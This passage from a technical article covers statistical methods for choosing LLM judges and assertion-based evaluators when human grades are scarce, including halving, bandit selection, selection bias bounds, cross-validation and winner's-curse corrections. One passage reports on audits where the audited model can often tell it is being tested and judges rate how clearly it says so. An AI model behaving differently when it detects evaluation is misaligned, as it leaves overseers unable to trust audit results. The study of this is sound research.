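On the medical task, EvalGen matched SPADE's alignment score with fewer assertions. The reported scores match what the formula gives for the rounded coverage and false failure rates, so the tie may not be exact. On the product task, EvalGen's assertions caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, while SPADE's caught about 24.

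The systems differed in their candidate pools as well as their selection rules, so these results don't show that EvalGen's rule is better. The researchers picked EvalGen's criteria by hand, while SPADE generated its own. One of SPADE's medical assertions checked for a neutral tone, which the researchers had not asked for, and SPADE split the check for the keys across more criteria than necessary. SPADE checked for negative product descriptions with a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used a language model. These differences in criteria and candidates could explain the entire gap on the product task.

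The systems also had different numbers of grades. SPADE received all 84 medical grades and all 100 product grades, while EvalGen received 16 for each task. Shankar and colleagues then scored both systems on all the outputs, so SPADE had already used every grade it was scored against, and EvalGen had used 19% of them on the medical task and 16% on the product task. This probably favored SPADE, which makes EvalGen's result on the product descriptions more impressive as a measure of the whole system. Comparing only the rules would require giving both the same pool and the same 16 grades, then scoring them on the remaining outputs, and even that would be weak evidence with just two tasks.

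### Successive halving

EvalGen and SPADE run every candidate on every graded output. That takes only 800 runs for 50 candidates and 16 outputs, but millions for thousands of judges and thousands of outputs. Successive halving reduces the number of runs by testing all the candidates on a few outputs, dropping the worst, and testing the rest on more outputs.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, used it to choose prompts for ordinary tasks, such as rewriting emails. Their version divides a budget of model calls equally among rounds and drops half of the remaining prompts after each. With 16 prompts and 320 calls, there are four rounds of 80 calls:

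| Round | Prompts left | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 |

Each of the two finalists gets 75 calls in total, compared with 20 if the calls were split equally among all the prompts. But a good prompt could do badly on its first five calls and be dropped. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) explains that racing, an older method, drops a candidate only when a statistical test finds it worse. Halving always removes a fixed share of the candidates, regardless of the strength of the evidence.

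Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, applied successive halving to a pool of 4,480 judges. No model wrote these candidates; they came from a grid that combined seven open-weight models, 80 prompts built from templates, four temperatures (which control the randomness of the output), and a choice between judging two answers in one order or both. The models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, had 7 to 72 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best judges of late 2026.

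The human grades were Chatbot Arena votes, each for one of two answers or for a tie. The researchers used 3,548 comparisons to choose judges and held out another 3,000 for testing. Their version kept roughly a third of the judges after each round:

| Round | Judges | Comparisons per judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 1,792,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 1,419,200 |

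They wanted cheap, accurate judges, so they ranked the pool on both cost and accuracy. The top group contained every judge that no other judge beat on one measure while matching or beating it on the other. They then set this group aside and found the next one the same way. After the last round, they took the judge with the highest agreement in each of three size classes.

The first cut was the riskiest. At an agreement of about 45%, a score from 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so two judges a few points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Some of that error affected all the judges alike, because they graded the same comparisons, and an outstanding judge was unlikely to miss the top 27%. But nobody ran the whole pool on all 3,548 comparisons, so the regret from early cuts is unknown.

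Halving reduced the total from 15.9 million judgements to 4.65 million, a factor of 3.4. The factor of 1,000 in the title comes from comparing a cost of about $2,100 with an estimated $2 million for a different procedure, in which every judge grades 20 models on a public benchmark such as AlpacaEval. That procedure needs about 4.5 times as many judgements per judge as a full run on the 3,548 comparisons. The estimate also assumes a price of 3 cents per judgement, while the open-weight models cost less than 0.05 cents per judgement. Most of the saving, a factor of about 64, therefore comes from the lower price per judgement, not from the selection method.

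These are the results on the 3,000 held-out comparisons, with a standard error of about 0.01 for each agreement score:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.33 | – |
| Always the longer answer | 0.42 | – |
| Tuned, small | 0.45 | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | 0.47 | $0.48 |
| Tuned, large | 0.49 | $0.48 |
| Arena-Hard's judge with GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | $1.20 |

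The best of the 4,480 judges matched an existing judge, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, at 40% of the cost. It beat always picking the longer answer by only seven points. The Arena-Hard judge ran on GPT-4o mini, so the comparison with it mixes the effects of prompt and model. The search for prompts may have gained little accuracy for large models. In an earlier test by Salinas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B with an untuned default prompt had an agreement of 0.50 on 6,500 Chatbot Arena comparisons. That sample was not the held-out set, so this score isn't strictly comparable with scores on that set.

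The tuned judges did better on a second test set, from the PandaLM project. The medium judge scored 0.78 and the large one 0.76, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for choosing the longer answer. The large judge was slightly ahead on Chatbot Arena, so the best choice may depend on which comparisons a team uses.

Among the top 100 judges from the first round of the search, those that scored both answers from 0 to 10 did best, as did those that judged each pair in both orders. Asking a judge for an explanation or for its own answer before the verdict lowered agreement. Salinas and colleagues caution that models with new abilities, such as reasoning, could change these findings.

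*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether this design helps newer models. The study made the two-score prompt the default in its evaluation software and compared it with existing prompts on the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the tuned design had a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for Arena-Hard's prompt. With GPT-5.4 nano, the tuned design and AlpacaEval's prompt both had a kappa of 0.11. The 95% intervals extend about 0.03 either way, so there is no sign that tuning improved agreement. Tuning did lower the cost with Gemini, from $1.14 to $0.47 per 1,000 judgements.

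All these kappas are low, partly because the answers came from 20 strong models and were hard to tell apart. When the researchers regraded 200 comparisons themselves, their own kappa was only 0.2. With such noisy votes, even a large improvement in a judge would be hard to detect.

Halving reduces the number of judge calls, but a team with few grades doesn't need many. Salinas and colleagues had thousands of free votes and used all 3,548 from their selection set. By contrast, running 50 grader prompts on 16 medical summaries takes only 800 judge calls, which cost less than a dollar at the prices above. Splitting the 16 grades into rounds would save only part of that and make the early cuts almost arbitrary. If the first round used four summaries drawn at random from the 84, about 20% of the time it would contain no bad outputs, and coverage could not be calculated.

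### When human grades are the scarce resource

Successive halving is one solution to a more general problem called best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, where each arm pays out at an unknown average rate and a player must find the best arm with as few pulls as possible. Shi and colleagues treat each prompt as an arm and each test of it as a pull. In the fixed-budget version of the problem, the number of pulls is set in advance and the player tries to maximize the chance of picking the best arm. In the fixed-confidence version, the player keeps pulling until that chance is high enough.

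Many bandit methods instead aim to maximize the total reward collected during sampling. Shi and colleagues argue that these methods are a poor fit for choosing prompts, since only the final choice matters. Another variant accepts any arm close enough to the best. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces it to Bechhofer's 1954 work, which required the chosen arm to be within a margin $\delta$ of the best with a specified probability. For evaluators, this means that regret will rarely exceed $\delta$, which is usually all a team needs.

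A single human grade can test every candidate evaluator, because running them all on the graded output takes very little compute. With slot machines, by contrast, each pull gives information about only one arm. The problem is therefore to choose which output a person should grade next.

The most useful outputs to grade are those on which the leading candidates disagree. The lenient and strict prompts give different verdicts on only 5 of the 16 medical outputs. Grades on the other 11 raise or lower both accuracies equally, so they can't change which prompt is ahead. On the 5 where the prompts differ, the lenient prompt matches the person's grade three times and the strict prompt twice, so the lenient prompt leads by 13 matches to 12.

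Grading only the outputs on which two candidates disagree can greatly reduce the number of grades needed. Suppose the earlier candidates P and Q, with true agreements of 80% and 84%, give different verdicts on 12% of outputs. Then on 8% of all outputs Q is right and P is wrong, and on 4% the reverse is true. A person would have to grade roughly 200 randomly drawn outputs for Q to come out ahead 95% of the time, but only about two dozen if P and Q disagreed on all of them. The team would still need around 200 ungraded outputs to find that many disagreements, which is more than the 84 in the medical example.

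With more than two candidates, a method has to decide which disagreements matter most. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, developed such a method, Select-LLM, for choosing among language models. Each candidate $j$ has a weight $p_j$, the estimated probability that it is the best, and all the weights start out equal. The method picks the input $x$ with the lowest value of

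$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} p_j\,p_k\; s\big(f_j(x), f_k(x)\big)$$

where $s$ measures how similar two candidates' answers are. A low value means that plausible winners give different answers. A person then writes the correct answer, and the method multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is now the similarity between the candidate's answer and the correct one, and $T$ controls how fast the weights change.

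The formula becomes simpler for assertions. Let $s$ be 1 if two verdicts match and 0 if they differ, and let $W$ be the total weight of the candidates that fail an output. The sum is then

$$W^2 + (1-W)^2$$

which is lowest when $W$ = 0.5. The person should therefore grade the output that divides the weight of the pool most evenly between pass and fail. A candidate that matches the grade gains weight, and the next choice depends more on disagreements among the candidates that are doing well.

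Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets and 156 language models by replaying existing results. It needed up to 82% fewer annotations to find the best model than the best alternative they tried. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) covers inputs that arrive one at a time and reports reductions of up to 72%. The candidates were language models, whose answers can differ in many ways. The reductions could be smaller for evaluators, because assertions return only pass or fail and many in a generated pool are near copies.

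The grades from such a method are also less useful for other purposes. They come from outputs on which the candidates disagree more than usual, so a candidate's score on them does not estimate its true agreement with human grades. In a large pool, they may even favor the wrong candidate if the outputs that divide the pool evenly are unlike the other outputs on which two finalists disagree. Estimating coverage and false failure rates takes even more care, because these rates depend on the numbers of bad and good outputs, which a deliberately chosen sample distorts.

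Recent work has come close to applying these ideas to judges. *Metric Match* (2026) chooses which outputs people should grade so that a few grades give a good estimate of one judge's reliability, but it does not try to find the best judge in a pool. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) chooses among combinations of model, prompting technique and temperature. It reduces the number of runs on benchmark examples, as halving does, not the number of human grades. Select-LLM's rule could choose among assertions with almost no changes, but these studies do not show how well it would work on a real pool of generated evaluators.

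Using a strong judge in place of the person would remove the shortage of grades, but the selection would then favor candidates that agree with the judge rather than with the person. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a judge scores several versions of a service and people check some of the scores. If the judge's bias differs between versions, even unlimited judge scores cannot guarantee finding the version people would rate highest. The same problem arises when a strong judge supplies the grades for choosing an evaluator. A candidate that shares the judge's mistakes gets credit for them, and collecting more grades from that judge makes the wrong choice look more certain instead of correcting it.

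## How much the winning candidate's score overstates its quality

Under a few simple assumptions, selection bias can be worked out exactly. Suppose a pool holds 20 candidates, and each has a true agreement of 75%. Their errors are independent, so one candidate's mistake on an output gives no hint about whether another is wrong there too. A person grades 16 outputs drawn at random, and the rule keeps the candidate with the most matches, breaking ties at random. (Real graded samples are often not random, which is a separate problem.)

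### Twenty equal candidates

Each candidate matches 12 of the 16 grades on average, but some are lucky. Let $F(m)$ be the probability that one candidate matches at most $m$ grades. The winner matches at most $m$ only if all $K$ candidates do, which has probability $F(m)^K$. The winner's expected number of matches is therefore

$$E[\text{matches}] = n - \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} F(m)^K$$

For 16 outputs, $F(15)$ = 0.990, $F(14)$ = 0.937 and $F(13)$ = 0.803. Their 20th powers are 0.818, 0.269 and 0.012, which sum to 1.10, and the remaining terms are negligible. The winner therefore matches 16 − 1.10 = 14.9 grades on average and appears to be right 93% of the time. The selection bias is 18 percentage points, but the regret is zero because every candidate is equally good. In 18% of samples, at least one of these mediocre candidates matches all 16 grades.

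The same formula gives the winner's expected score for other pools of equal candidates with a true agreement of 75%:

| Candidates | 16 outputs | 50 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 82% | 80% |
| 20 | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| 100 | 98% | 89% | 85% |

More grades help a lot, and a larger pool hurts less than one might expect. With 100 outputs, going from 20 candidates to 100 adds less than 3 points of bias. For large samples, the expected score is roughly

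$$A + m_K\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

where $A$ is the common true agreement and $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100). The approximation is good at 100 outputs. At 16 it gives 95% for 20 candidates, which is too high, because it ignores the ceiling at 100%.

The bias can be large even when the candidates are not independent, and real candidates rarely are. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated data sets of pure noise, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. They tuned one setting of a simple classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and kept the value with the lowest error. The candidates differed only in that setting, so they must have had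 much in common. The lowest error still averaged 37.8%, and it was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

### One better candidate

Now suppose one of the 20 candidates has a true agreement of 85%, while the other 19 stay at 75%. With 16 outputs, the better candidate matches 13.6 grades on average. The luckiest of the other 19 matches 14.9. The rule picks the better candidate only 20% of the time, so the expected true agreement of its choice is

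$$0.20 \times 85\% + 0.80 \times 75\% = 77\%$$

Picking a candidate blindly would give 75.5%, so 16 grades buy a gain of about 1.5 points out of a possible 9.5.

| | 16 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better candidate | 20% | 71% |
| Winner's expected score | 93.9% | 85.8% |
| Winner's expected true agreement | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| Selection bias | 16.9 points | 3.7 points |
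| Regret | 8.0 points | 2.9 points |

Selection bias can mislead a team even if it picks the best candidate, because a team that sees an inflated score of 94% may let the evaluator run without supervision. Testing the winner on fresh grades would correct the score, but it wouldn't recover the quality lost by picking a worse candidate (the regret).

Adding candidates can increase regret enough to make the result worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two families of classifiers on 13 benchmark data sets. In the small family, one setting controlled the influence of all the features. The large family had a separate setting for each feature, so it contained every classifier in the small family, and its best member had to be at least as good. But the small family did significantly better on most of the data sets, while the large family did significantly better on only one. On a heart disease data set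 with 170 training examples and 13 features, the large family's winner had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher error on test data (22.8% against 16.7%).

### A guarantee for every candidate at once

These calculations need the candidates' true agreements, which a team doesn't have. A guarantee that works for any values comes from two standard inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the score of one candidate, fixed in advance, can stray from its true agreement:

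$$P\left(|\hat{A}_k - A_k| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The union bound adds up these probabilities. The chance that at least one of $K$ candidates strays by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 20 candidates, 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05) and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 334 grades. With 16 grades the margin is 0.46, so if the winner scores 94%, we can be 95% confident only that its true agreement is above 48%. The margin is 0.41 with 20 grades, 0.26 with 50 and 0.18 with 100.

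$K$ appears only inside a logarithm because the chance of a large error falls exponentially as grades accumulate. With a margin of 0.1, each additional grade multiplies the bound on that chance by about 0.98, so 35 additional grades halve it. Doubling the pool doubles the bound, so it takes 35 more grades to offset, whether the pool grows from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. A pool of 2,000 needs about 565 grades, 1.7 times as many as a pool of 20. Halving the margin has a much larger effect, quadrupling the number of grades needed.

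The formula applies only if every candidate in the pool was written without using the grades. When a model rewrites candidates in response to their scores, $K$ must include the candidates it could have written as well as those it did.

A bound on the error in the scores also limits the regret. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the winner's true agreement is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best candidate's, because the winner's score may be too high by $\varepsilon$ and the best candidate's too low by $\varepsilon$. With 334 grades, this guarantees a regret below 20 points, but the regret in the example cannot exceed 10 points anyway. Guaranteeing a regret below 10 points requires $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and about 1,340 grades, although the average regret is only 2.9 points with 100 grades.

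The bound is cautious partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, a true agreement of 50%. If 20 candidates each have a true agreement of 75% and are scored on 100 human grades, the winner's score is at most 11 points too high in 95% of samples, compared with the 18 points given by the bound.

### When candidates make the same errors

The union bound is also pessimistic because it treats the candidates' errors as if they never coincided. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) used the overlap in models' errors to explain why researchers could test models on the same benchmark images for years with little sign of overfitting. They compared 66 image classifiers that averaged 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared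 with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

When two candidates are this similar, a lucky sample tends to raise both scores, so the second candidate adds little to the chance of an extreme winning score. Mania and colleagues proved a bound that takes similarity into account. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees scores within one point of the truth for about 257,000 classifiers at once. The new bound allows about four times as many.

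Reducing the effective number of candidates by a factor of four helps a team with 20 candidates only a little, because the number of grades needed grows with the logarithm of the pool size. If the 20 behave like 5, the Hoeffding formula requires 265 grades instead of 334. If all 20 were identical, it would still require 184, because a single candidate's score is noisy too. The paper's closed formula helps even less when there are few grades. At 16 grades, its margin is at least 0.74, worse than the ordinary bound's 0.46, because its constants suit large samples.

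Similarity among the candidates reduces the actual bias more than it tightens the guarantee. Mania and colleagues describe a simple model in which every candidate gets the easy items right and the candidates err independently on the rest. Suppose 64% of the outputs are easy and each candidate is right on 30% of the others. The true agreement is then 75% and the similarity 85%, close to the ImageNet figures. With 20 candidates and 16 grades, the winner's expected score is 88%, about what six independent candidates would produce. Similarity therefore cuts the selection bias from 18 points to 13, but the winner's score is still misleading.

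The similarity of generated evaluators varies from pool to pool. Ten paraphrases of a grader prompt may return nearly identical verdicts, while prompts with different thresholds can differ often. For pass-or-fail evaluators, a team can measure similarity without human grades by running the pool on a set of outputs and counting how often each pair returns the same verdict. High similarity also limits the regret, since candidates that rarely return different verdicts can't differ much in true agreement.

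### Prompts as a small class

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give another reason for optimism in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They argue that people can tune prompts on a data set without much overfitting because prompts are short, so there are few possible prompts compared with the possible settings of a neural network, and even fewer plausible ones.

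They made this precise with a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces the count of candidates with a probability $P(\theta)$ assigned to each prompt $\theta$ before anyone sees the data. Here a language model supplies the probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate $R$ and the error rate $r$ on $n$ examples satisfy

$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\theta) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

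The term $-\ln P(\theta)$ takes the place of $\ln K$ in the union bound. This penalty is small for a short, natural prompt, which has a high probability, and larger for a long or strange one.

With large data sets, the bound can be impressively close to the measured error. Akinwande and colleagues tested existing handwritten prompts and prompts from their own automatic search on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They calculated the bound using probabilities from LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023. For ImageNet, a set of handwritten prompts had an error of 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%.

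The same paper found quite different results in a test with few labels. The test used 20 images per class and a search that built prompts one word or word fragment at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the training error was 2.0% but the test error was 13.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the errors were 15.6% and 36.7%. The bounds on test error were about 63% in both cases. So prompts do overfit when labels are scarce and the search is wide, even with 200 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100.

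Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to tighten such bounds for smaller samples. They report that the earlier method gives no useful guarantee below about 1,000 examples. They improved the bound by having a language model rate each prompt's probability after reading a description of the task. They tested this on hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model far behind those of late 2026, using at most 160 labelled comments per prompt. Their best guarantee was an error of at most 46.8%, for a prompt whose test error was 11.2%. That guarantee alone would not be enough for a team to rely on a judge.

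This argument adds nothing for a fixed pool of 20, because the pool is already a small class. In the hate-speech test, the prompt with the best guarantee was "Is this hate speech?" Its log-probability was −17.4, so its penalty is much larger than the $\ln 20 = 3.0$ for a pool of 20. The argument matters more when a search can reach any prompt and nobody can count the candidates.

When Madras and colleagues searched for the lowest training error in the hate-speech test, they got a long prompt with an error of 8.7% in training and 14.1% in testing. When they also penalized improbable wording, they got the short prompt, with an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% in testing. This is one data set and one model, so it doesn't establish that plain prompts generalize better, but it is a reason to prefer the simpler of two candidates with similar scores.

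### The price of a held-out set

A held-out set gives an honest score but leaves fewer grades for selection. In the pool with one candidate at 85% and 19 at 75%, holding out half of the grades has these effects:

| Total grades | True agreement, all grades used to choose | True agreement, half used to choose | Standard error of the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.4% | 76.5% | 13 points |
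| 50 | 79.6% | 77.8% | 8 points |
| 100 | 82.1% | 79.6% | 6 points |

With 20 grades, holding some out lowers the winner's quality only slightly, but only because the choice was already poor. The chance of picking the better candidate drops from 24% to 15%, and the 95% interval around the held-out score would extend about 26 points either way. With 100 grades, the team gives up 2.5 points of true agreement for an interval of about 11 points either way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the score is for, since a team that will use the winner regardless of its score gains little from measuring it.

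*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an apparent gain can disappear on held-out data. The paper is about automated audits, in which one model puts another through invented scenarios to look for misbehavior. The audited model can often tell that it is being tested. To measure this, the researchers showed the audited model an audit transcript next to a transcript of real use and asked which looked more realistic. An audit's realism win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

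In one experiment, each audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced several versions of the conversation, typically eight, and the researchers looked for the most realistic one by comparing each version with 20 real transcripts. When they used the same 20 comparisons to choose a version and to score it, the average win rate was 25.8%. When they used half of the comparisons to choose and the other half to score, it was 17.6%. Always taking the first version gave 13.7%, so selection appeared to add 12 points but added only about 4 when the scoring used separate comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits with only one version. The 8-point drop for Sonnet 4.6 slightly overstates the selection bias, because choosing with half of the comparisons also makes the choice worse.

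The result of a single split depends on which items land in which half. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore averaged over all 63,504 balanced ways to split the comparisons. For Sonnet 4.6, results from single splits ranged from 12.4% to 22.2%. Averaging takes only computing time, but it can't make up for having few comparisons.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation avoids permanently setting aside half of the grades. It repeats the whole selection many times, each time without some of the graded outputs, and tests each winner on the outputs left out. The team then makes its final choice using all the grades. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Stone and stresses that choosing a model and assessing it require different procedures.

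For a fixed pool of evaluators, the steps are simple:

1. Run every candidate on every graded output, and store the verdicts.
2. Set one output aside, and find the candidate that matches the most grades on the others.
3. Record whether that candidate matches the grade of the output set aside.
4. Repeat for every output, and report the share of matches.

This needs no extra grades or judge calls, because the verdicts already exist. If the graded outputs are a random sample, the reported share is an unbiased estimate of the average true agreement that the selection rule would achieve with one fewer grade.

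Nested cross-validation estimates how well the selection rule performs, rather than the particular winner, and the estimate can be erratic. Suppose the two leading candidates, P and Q, each match 14 of 16 grades and miss different outputs. When nested cross-validation sets aside an output that P misses, P matches 14 of the other 15 and Q matches only 13, so the rule picks P, which is wrong about the output set aside. The rule also picks the wrong candidate for each of the other three outputs on which P and Q differ. Nested cross-validation therefore reports 12 of 16, or 75%, although both candidates score 87.5%. Such results average out over many samples, but a team has only one sample and can't rely on this.

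On Varma and Simon's noise data, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the 37.8% from ordinary cross-validation. In a test with real differences between the classes, it gave 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these slight overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the result on noise, where more training data doesn't help. A more likely cause is that they always used exactly 20 samples per class, so setting one aside left its class in the minority and biased the classifier against it.

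Cawley and Talbot made a similar comparison on their 13 data sets. Choosing the settings once on all the data, before cross-validation, made the error look lower on every data set, but by at most 1.2 percentage points. Each data set had at least 140 training examples and real patterns to learn, and they tuned only two settings. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* likewise notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Nested cross-validation is therefore most needed when there are many candidates and few grades, which is also when it is least precise.

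If the tests were independent, the standard error in the running example would be about 9, 6 and 4 points with 20, 50 and 100 grades. But the repeated selections share nearly all their grades, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation exists, so a team can't measure this uncertainty reliably.

### Correcting the winner's score

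It is also possible to keep all the grades for selection and adjust the winner's score afterwards. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error among the candidates. For 20 candidates and an overall risk of 5%, each gets 0.25%. The lower limit for the winner is then the true agreement at which a single candidate would have a 0.25% chance of scoring as well as the winner did. This works however strongly the candidates' errors are related. For a winner with a score of 90%, exact binomial calculations give these limits:

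| Grades | Lower limit, ignoring selection | Lower limit, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 59% |
| 50 | 80% | 73% |
| 100 | 84% | 79% |

The correction subtracts 5 points from the winning candidate's score with 100 grades and 13 points with 20. The resulting limit of 59% with 20 grades is little evidence of how well an evaluator gives pass-or-fail verdicts.

The correction treats every candidate as a possible winner, even one that was far behind. Andrews and colleagues (2024) proposed a sharper method, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) summarizes. If the scores have roughly normal distributions and independent errors, the winner's score, given that it beat the runner-up's, follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The method's estimate is the true agreement that would put the observed score at the median of this distribution. When the winner is far ahead, the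 cutoff has little effect and the correction is small.

The interval can become infinitely long when the top two scores are close. Suppose the winner scored 94% and the runner-up 93%. A poor candidate that happened to beat 93% would probably have scored just above it, so the observed score can't rule out a very low true agreement. To keep the interval finite, Andrews and colleagues combined the method with a wider interval that covers all candidates at once. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that this hybrid guarantees less. Its intervals contain the true agreement in 95% of all possible samples, but not necessarily in 95% of those in which a particular candidate wins.

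The top scores are often close when there are few grades. Among 20 equally good candidates scored on 16 graded outputs, two or more tie for first place about half the time. The conditional method also helps less when the whole pool is good. For tests of whether the winner exceeds some threshold, *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that this method can beat a plain correction for all candidates only if the true quality of some of them is below the threshold.

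Newer methods relax some of the assumptions. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, allow any dependence between the candidates' scores, which suits evaluators that all grade the same outputs. Their correction also adapts to how severe the selection bias is. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, deliberately add randomness to the selection and mention top-ranked models on leaderboards as an application. Their theory relies on large-sample approximations, which are doubtful for pass-or-fail scores on 20 outputs. For samples that small, the exact binomial limit is cruder but safer.

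### Comparing two finalists

None of these corrections shows whether the winner is better than the runner-up. For that, a paired test compares the two on the same outputs, so that easy and hard outputs affect both alike. For pass-or-fail verdicts, only the outputs on which they differ count. Let $b$ be the number on which only one finalist is right, and $c$ the number on which only the other is. If the finalists are equally good, each difference is like a coin flip, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

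$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The value of $p$ is capped at 1 when $b = c$. If all five of five differences favor the same candidate, $p$ = 0.06, so reaching the usual 5% level requires at least six differences. The lenient and strict prompts for personal data differ on five of the 16 outputs and split them 3 to 2, which is no evidence that either is better.

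The number of grades needed to tell two finalists apart depends on how often they differ. Suppose their true agreements are 80% and 84%, and they differ on 12% of outputs. A sample of 20 grades will typically include two or three differences, and only 3% of samples will include six or more, the fewest that can reach the 5% level. With 50 grades, a typical split is 4 to 2 ($p$ = 0.69), and with 100 it is 8 to 4 ($p$ = 0.39). A typical sample would need around 350 grades to reach the 5% level. A 10-point gap is easier to detect. If the finalists differ on 20% of outputs, 100 grades typically produce a split of 15 to 5 ($p$ = 0.04).

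The test is valid only for two candidates chosen without looking at these grades. The winner of a pool of 20 was partly lucky on these grades, so comparing it with a default evaluator on the same outputs favors the winner. To correct for this, a team can use fresh grades or multiply $p$ by the number of candidates. A team doesn't need a significant result to choose, though. If two finalists cost the same and are otherwise equal, the one with more matches is the better choice, even at $p$ = 0.39. The test matters when switching takes money or effort, or when one finalist is simpler or cheaper.

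Ahlqvist and colleagues faced this kind of decision when they chose a judge for their audits. The judge had to rate, from 1 to 10, how clearly the audited model said it was being tested. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand, and the team compared the ratings from seven judge configurations with these. Some configurations rated one quality per call, while others rated about forty.

| Judge | Qualities per call | Spearman's rho | Average error, in points |
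|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | one | 0.815 | 1.60 |
| Average of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | one | 0.799 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | all | 0.763 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | one | 0.701 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | all | 0.490 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | one | 0.247 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | all | 0.162 | 3.08 |

To compare the top two, they used a paired bootstrap, which works for scores, such as correlations, that aren't simple counts of matches. It draws 65 transcripts at random from the original 65, with repeats allowed, computes both correlations on that draw, and subtracts one from the other. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. Averaging the two judges gave a correlation 0.016 lower than Opus 5 alone, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.060 to +0.015, so the sample could not show which was better.

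Pairing made this interval much narrower than separate intervals would suggest. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.80 on 65 items has an interval from about 0.69 to 0.87. The difference between the two configurations is less uncertain because Opus 5 supplies half of the average, so their correlations tend to rise and fall together. A difference larger than 0.06 is unlikely, but the interval doesn't show that the two are equal. The 65 ratings were clearly enough to reject GPT-5.4 but too few to rank the leaders.

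The ratings also have weaknesses that a bootstrap can't detect. The researcher read the judges' scores and explanations while rating, which may have pulled the ratings toward the judges' scores, although the judges' names were hidden. The sample of 65 transcripts also included only ones that at least one judge had flagged.

Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the average of the two judges' scores. It had the lowest average error and depended less on the quirks of one model. It also gave them a score when one judge refused to rate a transcript.

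## Rewriting evaluators repeatedly against the same grades

A fixed pool of evaluators may contain no good candidate, however many grades a team collects. Adaptive search tries to write one. Software scores an evaluator against the human grades and shows its mistakes to a language model, which rewrites the evaluator's prompt. The software keeps the new version if it scores better, then repeats the cycle. The grades therefore influence the wording of every candidate as well as the choice among them.

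### One loop in detail

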